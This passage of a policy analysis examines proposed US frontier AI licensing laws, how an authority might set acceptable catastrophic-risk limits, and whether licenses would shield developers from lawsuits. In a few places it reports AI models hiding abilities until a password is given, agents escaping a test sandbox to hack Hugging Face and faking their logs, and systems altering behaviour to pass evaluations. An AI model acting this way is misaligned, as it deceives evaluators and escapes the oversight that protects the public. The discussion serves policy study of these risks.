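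The FRONTIER Act's test is more permissive than it sounds. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass because its benefits outweigh its risk. Now suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk. The Learned Hand formula would require the company to install it, since it would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, but the Act's test would not, because the model passes without it.

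A very large developer could also fail the test and carry on. Its auditor would report to Commerce and the company at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the auditor seven more days to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that skip these steps but no fine for a bad result. It also requires Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that clause could refer to mistakes by auditors rather than developers.

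#### When Commerce could stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was too urgent to give it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order with adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

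The strength of this power depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, the Secretary could argue that any model that poses such a chance today qualifies. A court might answer that Congress would not have written an emergency power to cover ordinary cases. On that narrower reading, some models would pose dangers that outweighed their benefits, but nobody in the federal government could halt them under the act because disaster was not close enough.

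The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised or politically motivated shutdowns. But if the Secretary of Commerce chose not to act, no other federal official could restrict the model for that reason.

#### What states could no longer require

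The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which caps the duties states can impose, would explicitly bar them from requiring certification, registration "or other approval" before a model is trained or released, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. The bill would not create a federal license to replace state licenses.

The clause bars only "new" obligations. Its effect on SB 53 is uncertain because "new" could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones or only those that states impose later. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's nuisance suit against OpenAI could presumably continue.

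Trahan's November revision would replace the ceiling with a floor. According to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

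### Blocking powers and voluntary access

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar held talks on a bill that would impose a duty of care and let courts block unsafe models. The bill would resemble SB 1047 more than a licensing system, because the government would have to persuade a judge to stop a release. Judges are more insulated from politics than a Secretary of Commerce, but they would depend on the government to discover the danger in time.

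Cruz blocked another proposal, for an AI Safety Board with 45-day access to models. Access lets officials learn what a model can do, but it is a license only if the developer has to wait for their decision.

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, officials see a model before release only if its developer agrees to share it. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump later announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy. The czar could not require licenses without a statute. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry."

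The table compares the three most detailed bills with the executive order.

| Proposal | Default rule | Who decides on release | Standard | Power to refuse | Power to stop | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | No release unless the developer takes part in testing | The developer | None | No | Only if the developer does not take part | No preemption clause |
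| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | No advanced AI without a charter and approval, and no superintelligence at all | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Rules the department would write, plus the statutory bans | Yes | Yes | Sponsors' summary mentions no preemption |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Release allowed once the developer has met its filing duties | The developer | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, as judged by auditors of the largest firms | For auditors only | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's revision would bar only weaker ones |
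| Executive order (June 2026) | Release allowed | The developer | None | No | No | A voluntary process displaces no state duties |

### After the midterm elections

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The Sanders–Casar bill was in committee in the autumn, and the Associated Press had described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up work on AI oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills after this Congress ends in January.

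The next Congress will be very different. In November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. That gives lawmakers a reason to act but little guidance on what to do, because a voter angry about a local data center may have no opinion on licensing.

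The new majority had not settled on a plan either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of dangerous models, though that authority would not amount to licensing.

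A licensing bill would also need Republican votes. Even if every Democrat supported it, the sponsors would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed it, as seems likely given his resistance to regulation, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

States may move faster. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates had promised to act on data centers and digital surveillance. If those states also legislate on frontier AI, the choice between Obernolte's preemption clause and Trahan's will affect many more legislatures than the three that had passed frontier AI laws by the summer.

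## How would a licensing authority decide that a catastrophic risk is acceptable?

A licensing authority would have to judge how dangerous a model is and compare that with the most danger it would allow. Researchers have described in detail how developers would gather the evidence and how officials would check it. They have said much less about where the limit should be, and nobody can reliably tell whether a model exceeds it.

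### Approval in stages

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues outlined a license that a developer would earn and keep by showing that it met safety standards. The developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people could control it, let outside experts examine the model, and reassess the risk if important new information emerged after release. The assessed risk would determine whether the developer could release the model and with what restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that no comprehensive set of tests yet existed to put such standards into practice.

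Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out a full procedure, modelled mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would run it in five stages:

1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much computing it intends to use and discusses the design with the agency. Most projects below the threshold need nothing further.
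2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the schedule, the safety measures and the security of its data centers, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application.
3. **Training.** Officials compare the model's measured abilities with the predictions. The agency also draws up a list of requirements for the finished model, called a certification basis, and the developer plans tests to show that the model meets each one.
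4. **Testing and decision.** The developer runs the tests and argues that the results satisfy the requirements. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests without announcing which, and may add its own. If it approves, it issues a deployment card that lists the permitted uses. Any other use is illegal.
5. **After release.** The developer reports incidents and keeps testing the model as people find new ways to use it. The agency inspects the company and can suspend or revoke the approval.

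The predictions in the second stage give developers a reason to be accurate. A developer that overestimates its model's abilities has to pay for security it doesn't need, and one that underestimates them may have its training run stopped. For example, the board could pause a run if the model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through and was still improving quickly.

Aviation's requirements are very specific. For instance, a plane's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador wanted AI requirements to be equally easy to test, and complete enough that a model meeting all of them would be ready for release. The proposal doesn't list these requirements, which is understandable because the list might be longer than the proposal itself. But choosing the requirements largely determines what counts as safe.

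Officials also have to be sure that the model they test behaves like the one the developer uses. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. An AI developer could similarly hide a model's abilities from testers, because researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. Salvador considered secret internal use of an uncertified model one of the hardest violations to detect, and suggested protecting employees who report it.

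### The burden of proof and the safety case

Drug regulation shows how approval shifts the burden of proof. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. According to Salvador, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first had only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug caused birth defects. A short deadline puts some of the burden back on officials, because they must find any problem before it passes.

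The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose half the experts who examine a model think it could help a novice build a biological weapon, and half think it could not. An agency that must prove danger before it can act will probably lose in court, but if the developer has to prove safety, the disagreement is a reason to refuse approval.

A developer could meet this burden with a safety case, the reasoned argument for a system's safety that Gary Marcus recommended to the Senate. Regulators in some countries already require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil installations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how they might apply to AI. A safety case has an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

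A developer might make a safety case about biological weapons like this:

- **Objective:** the chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million per year.
- **Argument:** an attacker without expert training must get through a difficult laboratory step, and the model gives no useful help with that step.
- **Evidence:** volunteers who used the model failed at the step as often as volunteers who did not, and biologists confirmed that there was no easier route.
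- **Scope:** the model runs only on the company's servers, and the argument expires after a year or after a set amount of further training.

A reviewer could challenge each part. The biologists may have overlooked a route, real attackers may be more skilled than the volunteers, or a better prompting method may reveal abilities that the test missed. These gaps are easier to find in an explicit argument than in a set of test results.

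Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its controls will contain the model, that the model can be trusted not to misuse its abilities, or that other trustworthy AI systems have vouched for it. Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments in 2024. They found no well-established methods for supporting the other arguments, so the available evidence will be weakest for the most dangerous models.

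There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in other industries, although most practitioners believe they work. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence because they are hard to write well and it is difficult to tell when one is bad.

Even a perfect safety case does not establish how much risk an authority should allow. If a developer proves that its model has a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a mass-casualty event, the model would fail a limit of 1 in 10 million but pass a limit of 1 in 100,000. Buhl and colleagues used the 1 in 10 million figure only as an illustration. They noted that regulators typically set the safety objective, though developers sometimes do.

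### Choosing the limit

Other industries have limits of this kind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected several:

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Flying an aircraft in the United States | Failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours |
| Running a nuclear plant in the United Kingdom | A member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

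If a risk falls between the two British figures, operators usually have to make it as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every reasonable precaution. For commercial space launches, Salvador cites an American limit of 0.0001 expected casualties from debris, toxic release and blast.

Koessler and colleagues distinguished risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm can be, from the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a company that picks a capability threshold implicitly accepts whatever risk remains below it.

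Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that a regulator or company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could lead to the harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Those capabilities would become the thresholds that trigger safeguards. Decision-makers would mostly rely on the capability thresholds because estimates of the risk itself were "highly unreliable", but the thresholds would still be based on the level of risk they had decided to accept.

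Someone still has to choose the initial risk threshold, and Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate people to do so. The choice depends on how to weigh benefits against harms, how much to spend on precautions and how to treat uncertainty.

Companies have mostly avoided stating how much risk they would accept as a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. According to the assessment, the company would be operating with some tolerance anyway, so it might as well disclose it.

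Many developers instead consider marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the best model already on the market, it moves with each release and can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose each new model makes an attack 5% more likely than the previous best model did. Every release looks minor, but after 15 releases the attack is about twice as likely as at the start. A regulator could make the total increase visible by fixing the baseline at a particular date, though it would then have to decide how to treat dangers that companies had created before that date.

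### The total risk from many licenses

Suppose an authority licenses a model only if its chance of ever causing a catastrophe is no more than 1 in 10,000. It licenses 20 models a year for ten years, and each has exactly that chance, independently of the others. The probability that none of the 200 models causes a catastrophe is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 200 times. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

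1 − 0.9999^200 ≈ 2%

The total depends on the number of licenses as well as the limit for each:

| Chance of catastrophe per model | 20 models a year for ten years | 60 models a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.06% |

Whether a given probability of catastrophe is tolerable depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If each model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, licensing 20 models a year creates about a 0.2% chance of one for each year of licensing. If the catastrophe killed 50 Americans chosen at random, any one American's risk of dying would be about 3 in 10 billion, far below the level British nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable. If it killed everyone, each person's risk would be 0.2%, 20 times the level those regulators consider unacceptable for a single plant.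 An authority would therefore probably need a much stricter probability limit for extinction than for the loss of 50 lives.

The 2% figure assumes that the models' risks are independent, which is a simplification. If all the models shared the same flaw, catastrophes would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 2%. It is more worrying that the authority could make the same mistake about every model. If its method understated each model's risk by a factor of ten, the true total would be about 18%, even though officials had followed the procedure correctly all 200 times.

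#### Why nobody would decide the total

If a statute has officials judge models one at a time, the total risk depends on how many models companies submit. Officials must approve every model that meets the limit, so if the number of applications triples, the total risk roughly triples too, without anyone having decided to allow the increase. The same problem arises when officials weigh each model's benefits against its risks, as under the FRONTIER Act. The tenth model with similar abilities may add almost as much danger as the first but much less benefit, because customers already have nine others. Officials would still approve it if they counted its full benefits rather than only what it adds to the existing models.

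Aviation's limit also applies to each flight hour, so the total risk it allows grows with traffic. US planes make more than ten million flights a year. If the average flight lasted two hours, the limit would allow about one disastrous failure every 50 years, or one every 25 years if traffic doubled. The public can accept this partly because a crash kills a limited number of people and investigators learn from it, but a society might not get the chance to learn from its first AI catastrophe.

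To control the total risk from all licensed models, Congress would have to cap the probability of a defined harm over a defined period. Suppose the cap were a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per decade. If 200 models shared this equally, each could have a risk of no more than about 1 in 200,000. A single model with a risk of 1 in 2,000 would use up half the cap.

The authority would then need to track the total risk from every model in use, and update it when it learned that an old model was more dangerous than expected. It would also need a rule for dividing the cap among developers. Equal shares would require a forecast of how many developers will apply, first come, first served would reward companies for rushing, and an auction would favor the richest firms. Most importantly, the authority would need the power to refuse an otherwise acceptable model because other companies had already used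 up the allowance.

Under a cap on combined risk, an old, risky model might take up room that a safer one needed, so the authority should be able to withdraw the old model's license. Some models might reduce the total risk by helping to defend against attacks, and officials would have to decide how much credit to give for that. A cap would also miss unlicensed and foreign models unless Congress counted them in some way. Despite these problems, a cap is the most direct way to get a public decision about the combined risk.

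### Can anyone estimate the risk?

All of these calculations require a probability for each model, and Salvador found no reliable way to estimate it for most AI risks, especially large future harms. Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell made a similar point in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Salvador quotes their argument that approval regulation belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks", which AI does not fit.

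If nobody dies from a drug in a trial of 3,000 patients, regulators can be 95% confident that it kills fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar patients. They would need about 30,000 patients to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Regulators can also draw on a century of records and withdraw a drug if deaths appear after it goes on sale.

A comparable trial for AI catastrophes would require releasing about 30,000 similar models without a disaster, which would take 1,500 years at 20 models a year. Developers can run millions of tests on a single model, but those tests measure its answers and actions, not how often it causes a catastrophe.

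An estimate therefore has to combine test results with guesses about everything else. If ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, the model adds about a 1% chance of a successful attack each year. A careful experiment might help to measure the model's effect on success, but not the number of groups. If there could be anywhere from one to a hundred, the estimate of added risk could vary by a factor of 100.

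Salvador describes a proposal to assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and then combine the probabilities. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the result can only be as reliable as the claims. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and reviewers are 99% sure of each, there is still almost a 10% chance that at least one is false. The model might be harmless even if a claim is false, but reviewers with that much doubt about the argument cannot use it to show that the risk is below 1 in 10 million.

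#### What happened in 2026

Salvador had suggested that regulators might make up for the lack of historical data by observing models on a large scale in a secure test environment, or sandbox. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a sandbox during an OpenAI test. The test provided strong evidence of danger, but only by causing some of the harm it was meant to help prevent.

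The agents' faked logs are also a reason to doubt evaluation results. Buhl and colleagues had warned two years earlier that systems might change their behavior to pass evaluations. If a model can recognize a test or tamper with its records, it may get a good result without being safe. Reviewers could look inside the model for signs of deception, but in 2024 even developers did not understand their models well enough to rely on this method.

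The attack also weakens inability arguments about hacking. A developer can hardly claim that its agents cannot break into a real company's systems after they have done so. It would have to rely on the safeguards around the agents, and the evidence for those is less mature.

If developers reported every loss of control, regulators could estimate how often small failures occur and whether new safeguards reduce them, but they would still have to guess how often a small failure would become a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell also warned of the "Lucretius problem", in which regulators assume that the worst event so far is about as bad as events can get. For example, an authority that studied only the Hugging Face attack might prepare well for data theft but poorly for a pandemic.

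### Is licensing feasible without an estimate?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, because more people can build dangerous models as training becomes cheaper, and those who intend harm will not apply for a license. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they added that a model's safety depends on how people use it. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the sender is running an honest business or a fraud.

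Salvador answers the first objection by arguing that the most advanced models need large data centers, which are expensive and hard to hide. This argument holds as long as the most dangerous models are also the most expensive to train. Salvador accepts that better algorithms would gradually bring dangerous abilities below any fixed compute threshold, and lists this among the most serious problems for the proposal. Licensing could still delay the spread of these abilities and give people time to prepare defenses, but it could not control them forever.

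Defenders can answer the second objection by proposing that the authority approve a model for particular uses. Salvador's deployment card and the scope of a safety case both limit approval in this way. An authority might allow a model in a hospital's closed system but not in a public chatbot. However, companies make much of their money from general-purpose products, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that it is virtually impossible to assess every possible risk of such a product individually. Narayanan and Kapoor's point therefore applies most strongly to licenses for general-purpose products, which are the ones companies would most want.

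In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues examined whether licensing is feasible. They pointed out that an authority needs criteria for granting and revoking licenses, often before it has seen the products. Salvador largely agreed, and thought that writing the requirements was perhaps the most threatening problem.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to begin without complete criteria. The law would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping AI systems safe and secure, and regulators would supervise them closely. Regulators would add more specific rules as they learned what worked. This approach assumes that officials are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules in advance. That seems plausible for safeguards but less convincing for the level of acceptable risk,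 because an official who decides whether a model is "safe" has to choose a level anyway, and may not disclose it.

Salvador also suggested that regulators might not need precise numbers. They could require companies to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, as long as it was not clearly unacceptable. British nuclear regulators use a similar standard, but they can estimate whether a plant is in the clearly unacceptable range. Experts may disagree about whether an advanced AI model is in that range. The standard would still be worth having because it would make companies adopt precautions, but it cannot show that the remaining risk is small.

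Buhl and colleagues took a stricter view, arguing that developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced model if nobody can make a convincing safety case for it. On this view, if the risk is too hard to measure, the authority should refuse the license rather than abandon licensing. This is the most consistent reply, but if the necessary science takes ten years, the licensing law will amount to a ten-year ban on the most capable models. Supporters of such a law should say this openly, because voters who approve of testing may not approve of a long ban.

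### What an authority could honestly certify

An authority that cannot estimate the risk can still certify what it has checked. For example, it could state that:

- its own experts had full access to the model for eight weeks and could not get useful help with a list of dangerous tasks
- the developer's safeguards withstood a specified set of attacks
- the data center was secure against criminal gangs, but not against a foreign intelligence service
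- independent reviewers found no serious flaw in the safety case that the developer had left unanswered

Statements like these could stop a careless company and give hospitals, banks and other customers better information than the company's advertising. They should carry a date, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. But none of them means that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, and a certificate that just called the model "safe" would mislead the public.

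The authority could also publish its best estimate as a range and explain why its experts disagree. Suppose they put a model's risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, and the legal limit is 1 in 1,000. The middle of that range, counting in powers of ten, is 1 in 10,000, so an official who used the middle would approve the model. An official who used the worst case would refuse it. If every power of ten in the range is equally likely, the average risk is about 1 in 920, which is just over the limit, so an official who used the average would also refuse it. The decision therefore depends on how cautious the authority has to be when the risk is uncertain. Congress could specify this in the statute, for example by requiring the authority to refuse a license whenever the upper end of its range exceeds the limit. Otherwise, officials will have to decide how cautious to be each time they consider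 a model.

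## Would a license protect its holder from lawsuits?

A license would usually give an AI company little protection from lawsuits unless the legislature wrote that protection into the law. English and American courts have mostly treated official permission as a sign that a company was careful, and have let victims try to prove otherwise. But Congress can override claims under state law, and the Supreme Court has found that Congress has done this for some federally approved products.

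Whether a license blocks lawsuits affects who bears the loss from an accident. If a licensing authority approves a dangerous model by mistake and the victims can still sue, the company may have to pay for the harm. If the license bars their claims, the loss falls on the victims, who never agreed to the risk and have now lost their right to compensation, or on taxpayers if the government steps in.

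### Permission from a legislature or from an agency

English law has a defense called statutory authority. In *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining* (1981), a Welsh villager sued over the smell, noise and vibration from an oil refinery. Parliament had passed an act that let Gulf compulsorily buy land there and build the refinery. The act did not expressly allow Gulf to run it, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that Parliament must have meant to allow this. Neighbors therefore could not sue over any nuisance that inevitably resulted from running a refinery on that site. Gulf had to prove that the nuisance was inevitable, and it remained liable for any it could have avoided.

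An agency's permit does not by itself provide this defense. In *Barr v Biffa Waste Services* (2012), households near a landfill in Hertfordshire sued over the smell. The operator had an environmental permit and argued that complying with the permit made its use of the land reasonable. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because Parliament had not taken away the neighbors' right to sue when it set up the permit system.

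California has a similar rule. Its Civil Code exempts acts done under the "express authority of a statute" from nuisance claims, but the state's courts read this exemption narrowly. In *Varjabedian v. City of Madera* (1977), the California Supreme Court let a family sue over the smell from a city sewage plant because the laws allowing cities to run such plants did not expressly allow the smell.

California is now suing OpenAI for public nuisance, which IBTimes UK described as harm to a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI has no license to cite in its defense. A license for its hacking tests probably would not have protected it unless a statute allowed its agents to break into another company's systems, and no legislature is likely to pass such a statute.

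The English defense also fits AI catastrophes poorly. A refinery smells every day, so Parliament can take the smell into account when it approves the refinery. But an AI catastrophe might never happen, so a developer would struggle to show that it was an inevitable result of running the model.

### Compliance as evidence of care

Under the usual American rule, a company's compliance with a safety statute is evidence that it was not negligent, but a jury may still find that it should have taken further precautions. This rule appears in section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. The main exception is for precautions that would have broken the law. For example, if a statute forbade developers to store users' conversations, victims of an attack could not claim that a developer was negligent for failing to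 search old conversations for signs of it.

Licensing documents could also help the victims. If a developer estimated the likelihood of a disaster in its application, the victims could use that figure to show that it foresaw the harm. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta has already used OpenAI's own statements against it, pointing out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

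### When federal approval displaces state claims

In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the catheter before it went on sale. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law preempted claims that the design and labeling were defective. Congress had barred states from setting medical device safety requirements that differ from federal ones, and the Court treated the duties that juries enforce as state requirements. Patients may still sue under state law if a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

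The Court has been less willing to block claims when officials reviewed a product less thoroughly. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application of the kind Medtronic had made. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA cleared through a procedure that averaged only 20 hours and mainly checked whether a device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

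Drug companies have less protection than the makers of approved devices. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinician injected her with an anti-nausea drug. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the manufacturer argued that the FDA's approval of the drug's label barred her suit. The Court upheld the verdict for Levine because Congress had not expressly preempted such claims and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. The majority added that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially as new risks emerge after approval. AI developers likewise know more about their models than a regulator does, especially as new risks emerge after release.

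Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a licensed catastrophic risk. In 1974, Karen Silkwood was contaminated with plutonium while working for a federally licensed plant in Oklahoma. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar the punitive award, even though only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The majority recognized that a state jury could in effect punish a company for conduct that federal regulators had allowed, but concluded that Congress had accepted this tension. Congress later barred punitive damages in some nuclear cases.

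Under these precedents, a federal AI licensing law with no provision on lawsuits would probably not bar most claims. A developer could still argue that a particular claim conflicted with a federal decision, for instance if officials had considered a safeguard and forbidden it. A bill that limits state requirements is riskier for victims because of *Riegel*. The FRONTIER Act poses this risk because it would limit new state obligations, although it would preserve general state laws.

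Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion in *Riegel*, also defended preemption on policy grounds. He argued that FDA officials compare the patients a device would help with those it might harm, whereas a jury sees only the injured patient. A jury in an AI case would likewise see the victims of a cyberattack but not the hospitals that had used the same model to fix their software. This is a serious argument when officials have good evidence about both groups, as the FDA can get from clinical trials. An AI authority does not yet have a reliable way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so preemption would make victims bear the losses when officials misjudge the risk.

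### Who would pay for a $2 billion cyberattack?

Suppose criminals use a licensed model to attack a power company. They destroy $1.5 billion of its equipment, and the blackout costs local businesses $500 million in lost sales. The police never find the attackers. Before release, the developer had rejected a $15 million safeguard that would have prevented the attack. The licensing authority had not required the safeguard.

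**If the statute does not mention lawsuits**, the power company can sue for negligence. The developer shows the jury its license, and the power company points to the rejected safeguard. If the power company wins, the developer owes it $1.5 billion. The local businesses would probably get nothing, because American courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

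**If the statute creates a presumption of care**, the court assumes that the developer was careful until the power company produces evidence that it wasn't. The power company would have to prove negligence anyway, so the presumption might make little difference if evidence of the rejected safeguard came out. Its effect depends on the grounds on which victims can rebut it. Texas, for instance, presumes that a drug's warnings were adequate if the FDA approved them, and patients can rebut this only on a few grounds, such as that the manufacturer withheld important information from the agency.

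If the statute preempts claims, the power company can sue only if the developer broke the conditions of its license. If the developer complied, the power company bears the whole $1.5 billion or passes the cost on to its insurers and customers.

**If the statute caps liability** at $500 million, the power company recovers a third of its loss. Congress has limited liability for nuclear accidents since 1957 under the Price–Anderson Act. In exchange, reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a common fund after a major accident. Together, the insurance and the fund would provide roughly $16 billion. Operators also give up several of their usual legal defenses if the accident is serious enough. A cap in an AI law would be much easier to justify if it came with guarantees like these.

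The choice of rule also affects whether the developer installs the safeguard. Suppose there is a 2% chance of the attack without the safeguard. Installing it would cost $15 million and prevent an expected loss of $40 million. Suppose also that the power company has a 60% chance of winning in court, or 30% if it has to overcome a presumption of care.

| Rule on lawsuits | What the developer owes if it loses | Its expected cost of omitting the safeguard |
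|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | $18 million |
| Presumption of care | $1.5 billion | $9 million |
| Preemption | Nothing, if it kept to its license | $0 |
| Cap of $500 million | $500 million | $6 million |

Only the first rule makes the safeguard worth its cost to the developer. The chances of winning are invented, and a company might also install the safeguard to protect its reputation. But even under the first rule, the developer bears less than half of the expected loss, so a legislature that weakens liability further needs something to replace it. If the licensing authority required the safeguard, preemption would do no harm here, but the public would then depend on officials to think of every safeguard that developers might otherwise have been held liable for omitting.

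### California's certificate of care

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for both licensing and private lawsuits. Senator Blumenthal's office wrote that where existing law did not cover new harms, Congress should ensure that "enforcers and victims" could take companies to court. The senators did not say whether a company could use its license as a defense, so the usual American rule would probably have applied.

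California came closer to creating such a defense. An early version of SB 813, a bill by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models. Each organization would have needed a plan for ensuring "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the victim could have rebutted that presumption. The law firm Pillsbury described the bill as providing "legal protection for certified developers".

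Certification would have been nominally voluntary, but it would have helped its holders in court. The presumption would have given a private organization's judgement legal consequences for victims who had no say in it. Legislators removed the presumption when they replaced the private certifiers with a proposed state commission and a system of independent verification organizations. They later dropped the commission.

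#### What Newsom signed

Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Senator McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". The final law is much milder than his original proposal. The state will designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations, but developers don't have to hire one to build or release a model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

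In a lawsuit alleging that an AI model caused harm, California's law makes an audit of the model "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case if the audit used a standard identified under that law. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law firm article on Mondaq, calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That would put California close to the Restatement's rule.

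An audit could also hurt the company that paid for it. The provision does not distinguish between good and bad results, so a plaintiff could cite an audit that found a serious flaw as evidence that the company knew about it. Companies that fear this might avoid audits. However, the law does not make a company liable just because it failed to meet an audit standard.

A good audit also would not necessarily show that a model was safe. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Under SB 53, each developer sets its own limits on catastrophic risk, so an auditor might find only that a company had followed a lax framework. A jury should give that finding little weight in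 deciding whether the company was careful.

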